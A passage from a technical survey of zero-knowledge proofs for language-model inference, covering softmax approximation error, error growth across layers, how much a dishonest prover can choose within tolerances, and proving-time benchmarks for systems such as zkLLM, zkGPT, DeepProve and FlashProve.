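None of these results isolates softmax. Sun and colleagues converted the entire model to integers, so rounded weights, normalization and activation functions also contribute to the increase. Errors can also cancel, since a wrong attention weight may happen to raise the probability of the correct next token. Still, poor approximations do raise perplexity. Wang also tried degree-7 polynomials over the same input ranges as the tables, and perplexity rose by 106% to 136%. Wang describes this as a naive fit, and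 systems that choose the range and degree together do much better.

### Cosine similarity

The *DeepProve* repository by Gailly and colleagues reports a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% between GPT-2 with 12-bit integers and the floating-point original. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and is 100% when they point in the same direction. At 99.6%, two vectors of equal length differ by about 9% of that length.

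Whether a 9% difference matters depends on its direction. Suppose a model's output scores for two tokens are 100 and 101, and the integer version's are 101 and 100. The cosine similarity is 99.995%, but the other token now has the higher score. Gailly and colleagues write in the DeepProve paper that the system has no significant loss in accuracy. Perplexity or the share of unchanged token choices would be better evidence for this than cosine similarity.

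Yang and colleagues evaluated the approximation accuracy of *OpenLLM* separately from its speed. They report improved numerical fidelity but don't quantify the improvement in their abstract.

### Tests of softmax alone

In one of two tests of softmax by itself, Wang compared 496,000 attention weights from rows of 8 to 128 scores with their exact values and found a mean absolute error of 0.0000072. In a row of 128, errors of this average size add up to an L1 error of 0.0009, about a tenth of the L1 error that Sun and colleagues report for rows 16 times as long.

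The other test replaced only the softmax in GPT-2-small, and the mean loss per token on WikiText-2 (the logarithm of the perplexity) changed by less than 0.0001. This is the most direct evidence that a table-based softmax can leave a language model's predictions almost unchanged.

*NanoZK*'s exponential table stops at x = 8, so the error can grow with row length. Irrelevant tokens can receive about 8% of the attention in a row of 256 scores, the longest that the circuit accepts. If the circuit accepted 2,048 scores with the same table, that share could reach 41%. A test on rows of up to 128 scores can't show how large the error gets in longer rows.

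In zkAttn, the theorem's bound and the absolute count both depend on the row length n through the ratio n/θ, so the output scale θ has to grow in proportion to n to keep either one constant. With one middle digit and θ = 2²⁴, the theorem's bound rises from 0.016 at 2,048 tokens to 0.044 at 16,384 and 0.125 at 131,072. The absolute count is only 0.004 at 131,072 tokens, so a single table would be accurate enough for long texts.

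The longest of the perplexity tests above used 2,048 tokens. Sun and colleagues also ran zkAttn on 4,096 tokens, but only to measure how much computation it required, because the OPT models weren't designed for texts of that length. Average perplexity would be a weak test for long texts, since most tokens are predictable from the few sentences before them. A better test would be to have the model retrieve one fact from far back in the text, where the relevant token shares attention with thousands of others that each have a small weight.

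### Error across layers

An attention error in one layer changes the input of every later layer. Transformers use residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The connection carries an existing error forward unchanged, and the layer adds any change that the error causes in its own output.

Wang measured the error on a transformer of width 256. The root mean square error was 0.00005 with one approximated layer and 0.00014, or 2.8 times as much, with all twelve. Wang concludes that the residual connections absorb errors. They may, but independent errors that simply add up would also grow by a factor of only about 3.5, the square root of 12.

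The appendix of the same paper gives less favourable figures for GPT-2-small. Each layer enlarges the error it inherits by about 5% and adds up to 0.00015 of its own. This formula gives an error of at most 0.0035 after twelve layers, and the measured error stayed below 0.004. These figures are for the largest error in any entry, not the root mean square. Growth of 5% per layer has little effect over twelve layers but becomes important over eighty, where the same formula gives an error of 0.15. Adding the errors without enlarging them would give 0.012.

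Jo (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML*, attributes this amplification to LayerNorm. Jo claims that in a pre-LN transformer, where each layer normalizes its input before using it, only the division by the standard deviation σ amplifies error in a way that depends on the data. Jo argues that if σ stays above some floor for typical inputs, one fixed precision is enough at any depth.

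The factor comes from the LayerNorm formula. Changing the second entry of the row (1, 2, 3, 6) by 0.01 moves its normalized value from −0.535 to −0.531. If all four entries are a hundred times smaller, the same change moves it from −0.53 to −0.14. After normalization, a vector's length has a fixed upper limit, whatever the input. The model's weights then limit how large the queries, keys and values can be, and therefore how strongly attention can magnify an error.

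Within those limits, attention's sensitivity depends on the data. Baek (2025) derives an error bound for transformers in low-precision arithmetic that includes the scale of the scores, the sensitivity of softmax in each row and a measure of how errors pass through the value matrix. If two tokens have equal scores, raising one score by 0.1 moves its weight from 0.5 to 0.525. If that token's score starts 10 below the other's, the same increase raises its weight by only 0.000005. Of the data-dependent factors, only 1/σ can become very large. Only the constant ε in LayerNorm limits it, to 316 when ε = 0.00001.

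A floor under σ limits how much the error grows in each layer, but even a constant growth of 5% per layer compounds. Keeping the final error constant at that rate takes about 0.07 additional bits per layer, or 7 bits for 100 layers. One precision is enough at every depth only if the growth per layer also shrinks with depth, for example because the vectors on the residual path get longer and σ rises. Baek proves an inequality in this direction, showing that residual blocks reduce the accumulation of error with depth. For models of practical size the difference is modest, since a designer can reserve the extra bits in advance.

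Jo notes that the question is the same for ordinary integer models and for computation on encrypted data, because it depends on the network and not on the proof system. The supporting measurements, made on the proof systems EZKL and *Jolt Atlas*, track how the work of proving grows with the number of layers. They test how much work a fixed precision would save, but not how small σ becomes in real models. The floor also covers only typical inputs. If an unusual prompt produces a vector whose σ is one tenth of the floor, LayerNorm magnifies errors ten times as much, and the chosen precision is about 3.3 bits too low.

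## What can a dishonest prover still choose within the tolerated error?

When a circuit allows a tolerance, several answers pass the same check, and the proof shows only that the prover used one of them. A circuit can also be inaccurate without giving the prover any choice. The cut-off in Wang's *NanoZK*, for example, makes the smallest exponentials too large, but no prover can replace them with other values.

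The length of a table can decide whether the prover has a choice of quotient. Suppose a circuit divides 47 by 10 and checks the remainder against a table. If the table runs from −5 to 4, only the quotient 5 passes, with remainder −3. If it runs from −10 to 9, the quotient 4 also passes, with remainder 7.

*zkLLM*'s row-sum check in softmax leaves a dishonest prover some choice, but its rescaling check does not. Although rescaling a number can introduce a rounding error of up to half a step, which Sun and colleagues describe as a tolerance, the number of permitted remainders equals the divisor, so only one quotient is valid.

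### The shift in zkAttn

In each row of zkAttn, a dishonest prover can choose only the shift. The scores are exact products of queries and keys, so the prover can't alter them. Once the shift is fixed, each difference between a score and the shift has only one set of digits, and the tables determine every weight. Only the row-sum check constrains the shift relative to the scores, and it passes for any total within E of the output scale θ.

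Sun and colleagues don't count the shifts that pass, but the number follows from their definitions. The shift is an integer at the score scale γ, and the exponential divides it by γ√d, where d is the width of a head. One integer step therefore changes the exponent by 1/(γ√d). A total change of δ multiplies every weight, and so the row sum, by e^−δ. If the row sum may differ from one by a fraction ε = E/θ, δ can lie anywhere between −ln(1 + ε) and −ln(1 − ε), an interval of length about 2ε. Dividing by the step gives

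number of admissible shifts ≈ 2εγ√d

For ε = 0.01, γ = 2¹⁶ and d = 64, the prover can choose from about 10,500 shifts. The paper doesn't state the tolerance used, so this value of ε is an assumption based on the reported L1 error. The published experiments use a score scale of 2⁶⁴, which allows about 3 · 10¹⁸ shifts. However, zkAttn ignores the lowest 48 bits of each difference, and counting in steps of 2⁴⁸ gives about 10,500 again.

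Many of these shifts produce the same weights because the tables hold rounded values. With one middle digit, raising the shift never raises a weight, so two different rows of weights always have different sums. At most 2E + 1 different rows can then pass, which is 1,311 for θ = 2¹⁶ and ε = 0.01.

The earlier example with the scores 2, 1 and 0 had a tolerance of 2,000. It accepts 192 shifts but only three different rows:

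| Shift | Attention weights | Row sum |
|---|---|---|
| 9,792 to 9,855 | 0.676, 0.248, 0.092 | 1.016 |
| 9,856 to 9,919 (honest) | 0.668, 0.245, 0.091 | 1.005 |
| 9,920 to 9,983 | 0.656, 0.241, 0.090 | 0.987 |

The ratios between the weights are the same in all three rows. In general they can change slightly, because scores with different fractional parts use different table entries. A very small weight can also switch between zero and the smallest positive value.

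The tolerance has to cover the largest error an honest prover can make, so a loose error estimate gives a dishonest prover more values to choose from. For 2,048 scores, θ = 2¹⁶ and one middle digit, the theorem in *zkLLM* bounds the error at 0.25. A row-sum table sized to that bound would accept about 268,000 shifts and let the prover change a head's output by 25%. The tighter estimate of 0.016 would reduce these to about 17,000 shifts and 1.6%.

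### From a rescaled head to a different token

Multiplying all the weights in a row by 0.99 makes the head's output for that token 1% shorter but leaves its direction unchanged. The prover can't use this to move attention from one token to another. The scaling saves no computation, so it doesn't help a provider who wants to run a cheaper model, but it could help one who wants a particular answer, for instance to a regulator's test prompt.

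LayerNorm does not cancel a factor applied to one head's output, as it would a factor common to a token's whole vector. The model first combines that output with those of the other heads and adds the result to the layer's input, so rescaling one head changes the direction of the sum. The prover can choose a separate factor for every row in each head and layer, which gives about 2.1 million factors for a text of 2,048 tokens in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads.

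Chosen errors add up faster than accidental ones. Suppose, for illustration, that changing one head's output for the last token by 1% moves the gap between the two highest output scores by 0.001. With 1,024 heads and random signs, the typical total is √1,024 · 0.001, or about 0.03. A prover who picks every sign to push in the same direction can move the gap by about 1. That would reverse a gap of 0.5, which accidental errors would almost never do, but not a gap of 5. The perplexity tests can't measure the real value of that 0.001 shift because they average over honest runs.

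The risk is mainly in near ties. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, reversing one near tie can change the rest of the answer. To find the right sign for each shift, the prover needs the gradient of the gap between the two tokens' scores, which takes one backward pass through the model, as in training. The verifier can't notice a suspicious pattern in the shifts because the proof hides them.

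### Attacks on other tolerances

None of the papers on zero-knowledge softmax or normalization discussed here reports an attack of this kind. The closest experiments come from systems that check floating-point inference by recomputing it.

In the system of Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, a challenger reruns the model and disputes any operation whose result differs too much from its own. To test the tolerances, they added small perturbations to the intermediate results and used gradients to make a chosen token win. For the language model Qwen3-8B, they found:

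| Tolerance per operation | Successful attacks | Gap closed by failed attacks, nearest targets |
|---|---|---|
| worst-case rounding bound | 6.4% to 12.6% | 18.9 |
| probabilistic rounding bound | 0.6% to 2.4% | 7.3 |
| measured differences between GPUs | 0% | 0.77 |
| measured differences, tripled | 0% | 2.05 |

Near ties may still be vulnerable despite the zeros. The attack aimed at tokens from across the vocabulary, and even the nearest fifth were about 18 below the leader on average. Within the measured tolerance, the attack narrowed that gap by 0.77 on average, or by 2.05 with the tolerance tripled, the safety margin that *TAO* uses. The same attack could probably make a token win if it started 0.77 below the leader, where it would have almost half the leader's probability.

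The number format also affects how easily a dishonest prover can hide a change within the tolerated error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the vectors passed between blocks of layers and later recomputes selected blocks in a protected part of the provider's hardware. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, many perturbations that changed the model's output were about as small as ordinary recomputation errors. With 32-bit numbers, the recomputation errors were three to four orders of magnitude smaller, well below the smallest successful perturbation. The paper adds that a provider answering in real time rarely has time to compute an attack, but it doesn't count this as a security guarantee. The time limit would offer even less protection in an audit, where the answer can wait for the proof.

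*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) combines a row's deviations using random coefficients and compares the total with a tolerance calibrated on honest runs. According to its analysis, a cheating prover can pass only if the deviations cancel exactly or their total is small enough to look like rounding error.

Sun and colleagues compare zkAttn's error with half-precision rounding, which reasonably answers doubts about the integer model's accuracy. The comparison doesn't address a dishonest prover, because a GPU's rounding errors aren't chosen to favour a particular token. The bfloat16 result suggests that errors of ordinary size can be enough to change the token when someone does choose them. But the success rates in these experiments don't carry over to zkAttn, because the attackers could change every entry of a vector separately, while zkAttn's prover has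 only one factor per row.

### Relations that remove the choice

In *zkGPT*, Qu and colleagues multiply the exponentials by the values before dividing by the row sum. If every exponential in a row shrinks by 1%, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same proportion, so the quotient stays the same apart from rounding in the exponentials. Only one integer then satisfies the exact rounding relation.

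zkAttn could adopt this division and keep its shift. For a head of width 64 and 2,048 tokens, it would need about 131,000 divisions, one per output entry, compared with 4.2 million attention weights. Alternatively, the circuit could require the smallest shift whose row sum does not exceed θ. The prover would show that the row sum is at most θ and that the next lower shift would push it above θ. With one middle digit, exactly one shift passes, but the prover has to prove a second set of exponentials.

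Exact relations also matter for the security proofs. Qu and colleagues prove that an output different from the integer model's prediction passes verification with negligible probability. In one case of their proof, the prover commits to a wrong intermediate value and makes all lookup queries consistent with it. They rule this out using the equivalence between the model's constraints and the lookup relations. A quotient without a range check, or a row maximum without a proof, would break that equivalence.

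Wang's soundness theorem for *NanoZK* assumes that each layer's relation encodes "faithful transformer arithmetic". If this meant exact exponentials, even an honest proof would count as false, so the theorem can only apply to the table-based approximation. There, the table and linear interpolation between its entries determine each exponential. The main text gives the softmax division as a = b · c, but a rounded quotient also needs a remainder. As in the example of 47 and 10, the remainder's permitted range determines how many values the circuit accepts for each attention weight.

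### The proved model and the served model

Even a circuit with only one valid answer proves the output of the integer model, not of the floating-point original. Qu and colleagues say the main limitation of *zkGPT* is that it can't directly prove floating-point inference. The integer version of GPT-2 is close to the original on average, with perplexity rising from 41.3 to 41.7 on the text collection PTB and from 48.4 to 48.7 on LAMBADA. But similar average perplexity doesn't guarantee the same tokens. If two versions of a model disagreed independently at 0.5% of positions, they would produce the same 200-token answer only 37% of the time.

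A floating-point model doesn't have a single correct output either, because the result of an addition can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 is 1. Yao and colleagues explain in a 2025 paper that GPU software reorders additions for speed, so the same network can give slightly different results on different hardware, or even in repeated runs on one GPU. A proof of the served computation would have to fix one order, which slows inference, or accept a range of results, which reintroduces a tolerance. Yao and colleagues write that zero-knowledge frameworks for machine learning support neither option.

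An honest provider can serve the integer model's answers. The proof then covers exactly what the customer received, although the model differs slightly from the floating-point original. If the provider serves the GPU's answer and proves the integer model separately, a single differing token leaves that answer without a valid proof. The circuit could accept any token whose score is close to the highest, but a dishonest provider could then choose any of those tokens.

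Wang lists unannounced quantization, the conversion of a model to less precise numbers, among the attacks that *NanoZK* should prevent. *NanoZK* itself converts the model to 16-bit fixed-point numbers, so a provider who uses it has to announce that conversion, including the scales and tables. The commitment covers only the converted weights. To show that these were rounded correctly, the provider would also have to commit to the original weights and prove the rounding of each one with a range check.

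## How much proving time do these operations take?

The fastest of the systems discussed here is Anthropic's *FlashProve*. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it proves 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, on one H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, while Benno and colleagues cite 100,000 to 1,000,000 times for general-purpose proof systems. Even with FlashProve, proving one response in a hundred takes 70 to 95% as much computation as generating all hundred. That limits the uses that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes, from consumer products to checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

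*DeepProve*, which certifies a finished text in one run, is slower but doesn't need a GPU. Gailly and colleagues report proving about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, with verification taking 1 to 3.7 seconds. Distributing the work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. The project's repository, *deep prove*, gives lower rates for a server with 24 cores and 504 GB of memory. Proving a 512-token sequence there takes 7.6 minutes for GPT-2 (67 tokens per minute) and 19 minutes for Gemma 3 (27 tokens per minute).

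In August 2026, the company Attestable published results for Google's Gemma 4 31B. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a sequence of 16,000 tokens. Attestable's system proves non-linear operations in floating-point arithmetic and converts only the matrix products to 8-bit integers. Attestable doesn't name its proof system or publish a soundness analysis, so outsiders can't tell how much of the speed comes from its choice of security parameters.

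These models differ too much in size to compare by token rate alone. A rough correction is to multiply the token rate by the number of parameters the model uses for each token, about 17 billion for Maverick. The table also includes *zkLLM*, which took 803 seconds to prove LLaMA-2-13B on a text of 2,048 tokens.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Parameters × tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
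| *FlashProve* | Llama 4 Maverick | one H100 | 110 | 1,870 billion |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | one H100 | 53 | 1,640 billion |
| *zkLLM* | LLaMA-2-13B | A100, an older Nvidia GPU | 2.6 | 33 billion |
| *DeepProve* (repository) | GPT-2 | 24-core server | 1.1 | 0.14 billion |

The best GPU rate by this measure has risen more than fiftyfold since 2024, partly because of a newer GPU. The measure leaves out attention scores, which make up more of the work as texts get longer, so results on short texts look better.

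### Laptops, small models and projections

Benno and colleagues used *Jolt Atlas* to prove GPT-2 inference in about 38 seconds on a MacBook Pro with an M3 chip and 16 GB of memory. Sumcheck took 16 seconds, generating the witness took 7.5, and the commitments and their openings took most of the rest. The example in their repository has outputs for 16 token positions. If the benchmark used the same input, *Jolt Atlas* proved about 25 positions per minute.

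*Jolt Atlas* also proved nanoGPT, a model with 250,000 parameters and four layers, in 14 seconds. EZKL, an older system, has a published time of 237 seconds, plus more than 400 seconds to generate keys. *Jolt Atlas* is therefore 17 times as fast on the proof itself, although the EZKL figure comes from its developers' blog and was not measured on the same laptop. Verification took 0.52 seconds with *Jolt Atlas* and 0.34 with EZKL. GPT-2 has 500 times as many parameters as nanoGPT but took less than three times as long to prove, so neither result can be used to estimate proving time from parameter count.

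Wang's measurements for *NanoZK* stop well short of GPT-2. On one Intel Xeon processor with 64 GB of memory, the times were:

| Width | Attention | Complete layer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 s | 6.1 s |
| 64 | 22.0 s | 39.5 s |
| 128 | 92.9 s | 94.2 s |
| 256 | 184.3 s | out of memory |
| 768 (GPT-2, projected for a GPU) | 25 s | 68 s |

These times exclude a setup that the prover can reuse, which took another 1,018 seconds at width 256. The feed-forward part of a layer takes 6.3 seconds at every width because its circuit has a fixed size, so attention is the bottleneck.

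Wang's projection of 25 seconds for attention at width 768 is optimistic. Wang assumes that proving time grows with the square of the width and that a GPU is 15 to 30 times as fast as the processor. Tripling the width from 256 to 768 would then raise the time ninefold, from 184 seconds to about 1,660, which a GPU 30 times as fast would cut to 55 seconds. The 25-second figure requires the full 30-fold speedup and a time that grows with the number of circuit rows, which only quadruples between those widths. For all twelve layers of GPT-2, Wang projects 14 minutes on one GPU and 2 minutes on twelve.

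Yang and colleagues tested *OpenLLM* on single operators, whole models and increasing numbers of layers. They report smaller proofs, lower verification overhead and speed competitive with interactive protocols, but their abstract gives no times.

A small proof isn't necessarily quick to check:

| System | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| *NanoZK*, GPT-2 | 83 KB | about 6 minutes (projected), or 30 seconds with 12 threads |
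| *zkLLM*, up to 13 billion parameters | under 200 KB | 1 to 3 seconds |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| *DeepProve*, GPT-2, 512 tokens | 10.7 MiB | 1.3 seconds |
| *DeepProve*, Gemma 3, 512 tokens | 27 MiB | 4.3 seconds |

In *NanoZK*, proof size barely grows with the circuit, but verification time increases. Checking one attention proof took 13 milliseconds at width 16 and 3.4 seconds at width 256. For a customer with an ordinary connection, downloading one 10 MiB proof is less of a burden than six minutes of computation.

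### The share of lookups

Qu and colleagues give the clearest breakdown of proving time. *zkGPT* proves GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds, of which lookups take 12.1, or 56%. Without constraint fusion, which merges neighbouring rounding steps, proving takes 33.2 seconds, of which lookups take 22.4, or 67%. Fusion therefore saves 11.4 seconds, 10.3 of them in lookups.

The lookup share is not the share of softmax, because *zkGPT* also uses lookups to check the rounding after every matrix product. How much of it belongs to softmax depends on the length of the text. Each layer of GPT-2 has 12 attention heads, two LayerNorms of width 768 and a feed-forward part with 3,072 activations per token. The number of values in each is:

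| Tokens | Attention scores | LayerNorm outputs | Activations | Share of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6,336 | 49,152 | 98,304 | 4% |
| 512 | 1,575,936 | 786,432 | 1,572,864 | 40% |
| 1,024 | 6,297,600 | 1,572,864 | 3,145,728 | 57% |

The values don't all need the same checks; in *zkGPT*, an attention score needs both a rounding check and an exponential. Still, softmax can't account for much of the 12.1 seconds on a short prompt, however difficult it is to encode. A benchmark on 32 tokens mostly measures matrix products, normalization and activation functions.

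### Single operations

Hao and colleagues timed operations separately. An exponential takes slightly less than 93 microseconds, or about 2 microseconds for each of its 44 multiplications. At that rate, the multiplication counts of their other protocols give the following estimates:

| Operation | Multiplications | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 80 | 0.16 ms |
| Reciprocal square root | 100 | 0.2 ms |
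| Softmax, row of 256 scores | 17,500 | 35 ms |
| LayerNorm, row of width 768 | 20,000 | 40 ms |

Exponentials account for 64% of the estimated proving time for softmax, checking the row maximum for 19%, and multiplying each exponential by the reciprocal of the row sum for 16%. Computing that reciprocal adds little because it happens only once per row. In LayerNorm, almost all the time goes to rescaling the outputs, which takes 24 multiplications per entry.

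Such estimates hold only for large batches. In another test, each lookup in a table of 4,096 entries took 69 microseconds, nearly five times as long as a whole comparison, which contains six lookups. The small batch probably explains the difference, because it spreads the fixed work of preparing the table over few lookups. Even so, Hao and colleagues found their method 2,571 times as fast as Caulk, a lookup argument with short proofs, which took 177 milliseconds per lookup in the same setting.

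### The GPT-2 comparison of 2025

Qu and colleagues compared *zkGPT* with four earlier or concurrent systems. *ZKML*, by Chen and colleagues, compiles models for a general-purpose proof system. The protocols by Lu and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues are interactive.

| System | Proving time | Proof or data exchanged | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 6,096 s | gigabytes | sum of published figures |
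| *ZKML* | 4,026 s | 7.8 KB | CPU |
| Lu and colleagues | 112.3 s | about 2.3 GB | interactive protocol |
| *zkGPT* | 21.8 s | 101 KB | CPU |
| *zkLLM* | 15.8 s | 126 KB | A100 |

*zkLLM*'s lead of 6 seconds doesn't show that it has the faster protocol, because its row mixes hardware and an A100 can run far more operations in parallel than a CPU. Qu and colleagues say that under equal conditions their matrix products are nearly ten times as fast as those of *zkLLM*. Wang's comparison also mixes hardware. Wang justifies this by saying that *zkLLM* has no public implementation, but Sun and colleagues have released their code.

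The figure for Hao and colleagues' system is the least reliable because nobody ran it on GPT-2. Qu and colleagues attribute more than 4,000 of the 6,096 seconds to normalization. GPT-2 has 25 LayerNorms, so a 32-token prompt has 800 rows to normalize. At 40 milliseconds each, that would take about 32 seconds. This estimate is crude, but an error in it is unlikely to explain a discrepancy of more than 100 times. The published normalization time may come from a small batch, or the total may cover a longer text. Until someone runs both systems on the same input, the claimed 279-fold speed-up is best disregarded.

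The systems also differ in what they prove. Gailly and colleagues describe *zkGPT* as a partial implementation for a single token and *zkLLM* as limited to components such as softmax, but Sun and colleagues say *zkLLM* proves the entire inference process.

This disagreement affects DeepProve's claim to be 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier work. The repository lists *zkGPT* at about 0.05 tokens per second, or one token per 21.8-second proof, while DeepProve's rate includes every token of a 512-token sequence. If the *zkGPT* run covered a 32-token prompt, counting every position would give it 88 tokens per minute, and DeepProve, at 174, would be only twice as fast. DeepProve's main advantage is that it proves a complete answer.

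### Longer texts

Matrix products with the model's weights take work in proportion to the length of the text. The number of attention scores grows with the square of that length, so doubling the text quadruples the work of zkAttn, *zkLLM*'s softmax protocol. LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers with 40 heads each, which produce 6.7 billion scores at 2,048 tokens. With 14 committed values per score, the prover must commit to 94 billion values for softmax alone, about seven times the number of weights in the model. At 4,096 tokens, it would be 376 billion.

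Attestable's results allow a rough estimate of the same effect in a faster system. Besides the 53 tokens per second for one sequence of 16,000 tokens, noze quotes 77 tokens per second for a batch of four sequences of 4,000. Both runs process 16,000 tokens, so they need the same work outside attention, but the single sequence has four times as many attention scores.

If the rates measure proving time, the long sequence takes 309 seconds and the batch 213. The batch has only a quarter as many attention scores, so the 96-second difference is due to the other three quarters, and all of the long sequence's scores take about 128 seconds. Attention thus accounts for roughly 42% of the time at 16,000 tokens and 15% at 4,000. It would reach half at about 23,000 tokens, and at 32,000 the rate would fall to about 37 tokens per second. Gemma 4 accepts up to 256,000 tokens, where attention would take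 up most of the proving time unless the system handles it differently. Two data points aren't enough to confirm this model, and batching may save time in other ways.

### Jo's separation principle

Making the exponential faster to prove would help most with long texts. Jo argues that a function's mathematical structure cannot make its lookups faster to prove, at least in one family of lookup arguments. The best-known member of that family is Shout, which *Jolt Atlas* also uses.

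In such an argument, the prover writes the position of a table entry as a *one-hot* vector, which has a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Take the first four entries of an exponential table, 256, 94, 35 and 13. To look up the third, the prover commits to (0, 0, 1, 0), and the result is the sum of the products with the table:

0 · 256 + 0 · 94 + 1 · 35 + 0 · 13 = 35

The circuit checks that every entry of the vector equals its own square, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the entries add up to one. The vector (0, 0, 2, 0) fails the first check, and (0, 1, 1, 0) fails the second. For long tables, *Jolt Atlas* splits a 64-bit position into eight chunks and uses a one-hot vector of 256 entries for each chunk.

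If the table held the squares 0, 1, 4 and 9 instead, the result would be 4, but the prover would commit to the same vector and prove the same two conditions. The work per lookup therefore depends on which entries the prover reads and how long their positions are, not on the values stored there. Jo calls this a separation principle. It implies, for example, that a function's low degree or symmetry does not reduce the work per lookup.

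A structured table can still speed up one step, evaluating the table's polynomial at a random point, which happens once per proof. For an arbitrary table of 65,536 entries, this means summing 65,536 terms. If the entries were exact exponentials, it would mean multiplying only 16 factors, one for each bit of an entry's position in the table. This saving makes little difference to the total proving time when a proof has millions of lookups.

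Special encodings of the exponential are consistent with this principle. zkAttn splits an 80-bit difference into five 16-bit digits, but a one-hot lookup with 16-bit chunks would also need five vectors, so the digits don't shorten the position, and the resulting factors must be multiplied together. The straight lines in *NanoZK* shorten the position from 14 bits to 10, but the remaining four bits need a range check and a multiplication.

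These encodings avoid the need for an unstructured table, whose polynomial no verifier could evaluate for 80-bit positions. The table term is secondary only if the table is short or the function has structure that the proof can use. For long inputs, a proof is impossible without such structure.

Other lookup arguments allow larger savings per lookup. In zkAttn, the prover commits to each digit and the function's output for that digit, but it can omit the outputs for the three lowest digits, which are always one because the exponential is close to one near zero. This reduces the number of committed values per score from 17 to 14, or by 18%.

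The principle also does not cover the number of lookups. zkAttn needs only one row-sum lookup per row instead of a division for every weight. That saving comes from the structure of softmax as a whole and is far larger than any gain from a better exponential table.

For the remaining lookups, Jo finds that the length of the position is the only setting that still affects the amount of work. In *Jolt Atlas*, an input known to fit in 32 bits would need four chunks instead of eight. Jo used this to reduce proving time while keeping the results bit-for-bit identical.

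*Jolt Atlas* also divides the inputs of some activation functions by 4, which makes the lookup table four times shorter but changes the results. Benno and colleagues report that outputs differ by up to 55 units at a scale of 128, or 0.43. They consider this acceptable for most tasks because these functions are nearly flat over most of their range. The same method would be too inaccurate for softmax. Dividing the scores 2, 1 and 0 by 4 changes the attention weights from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25.
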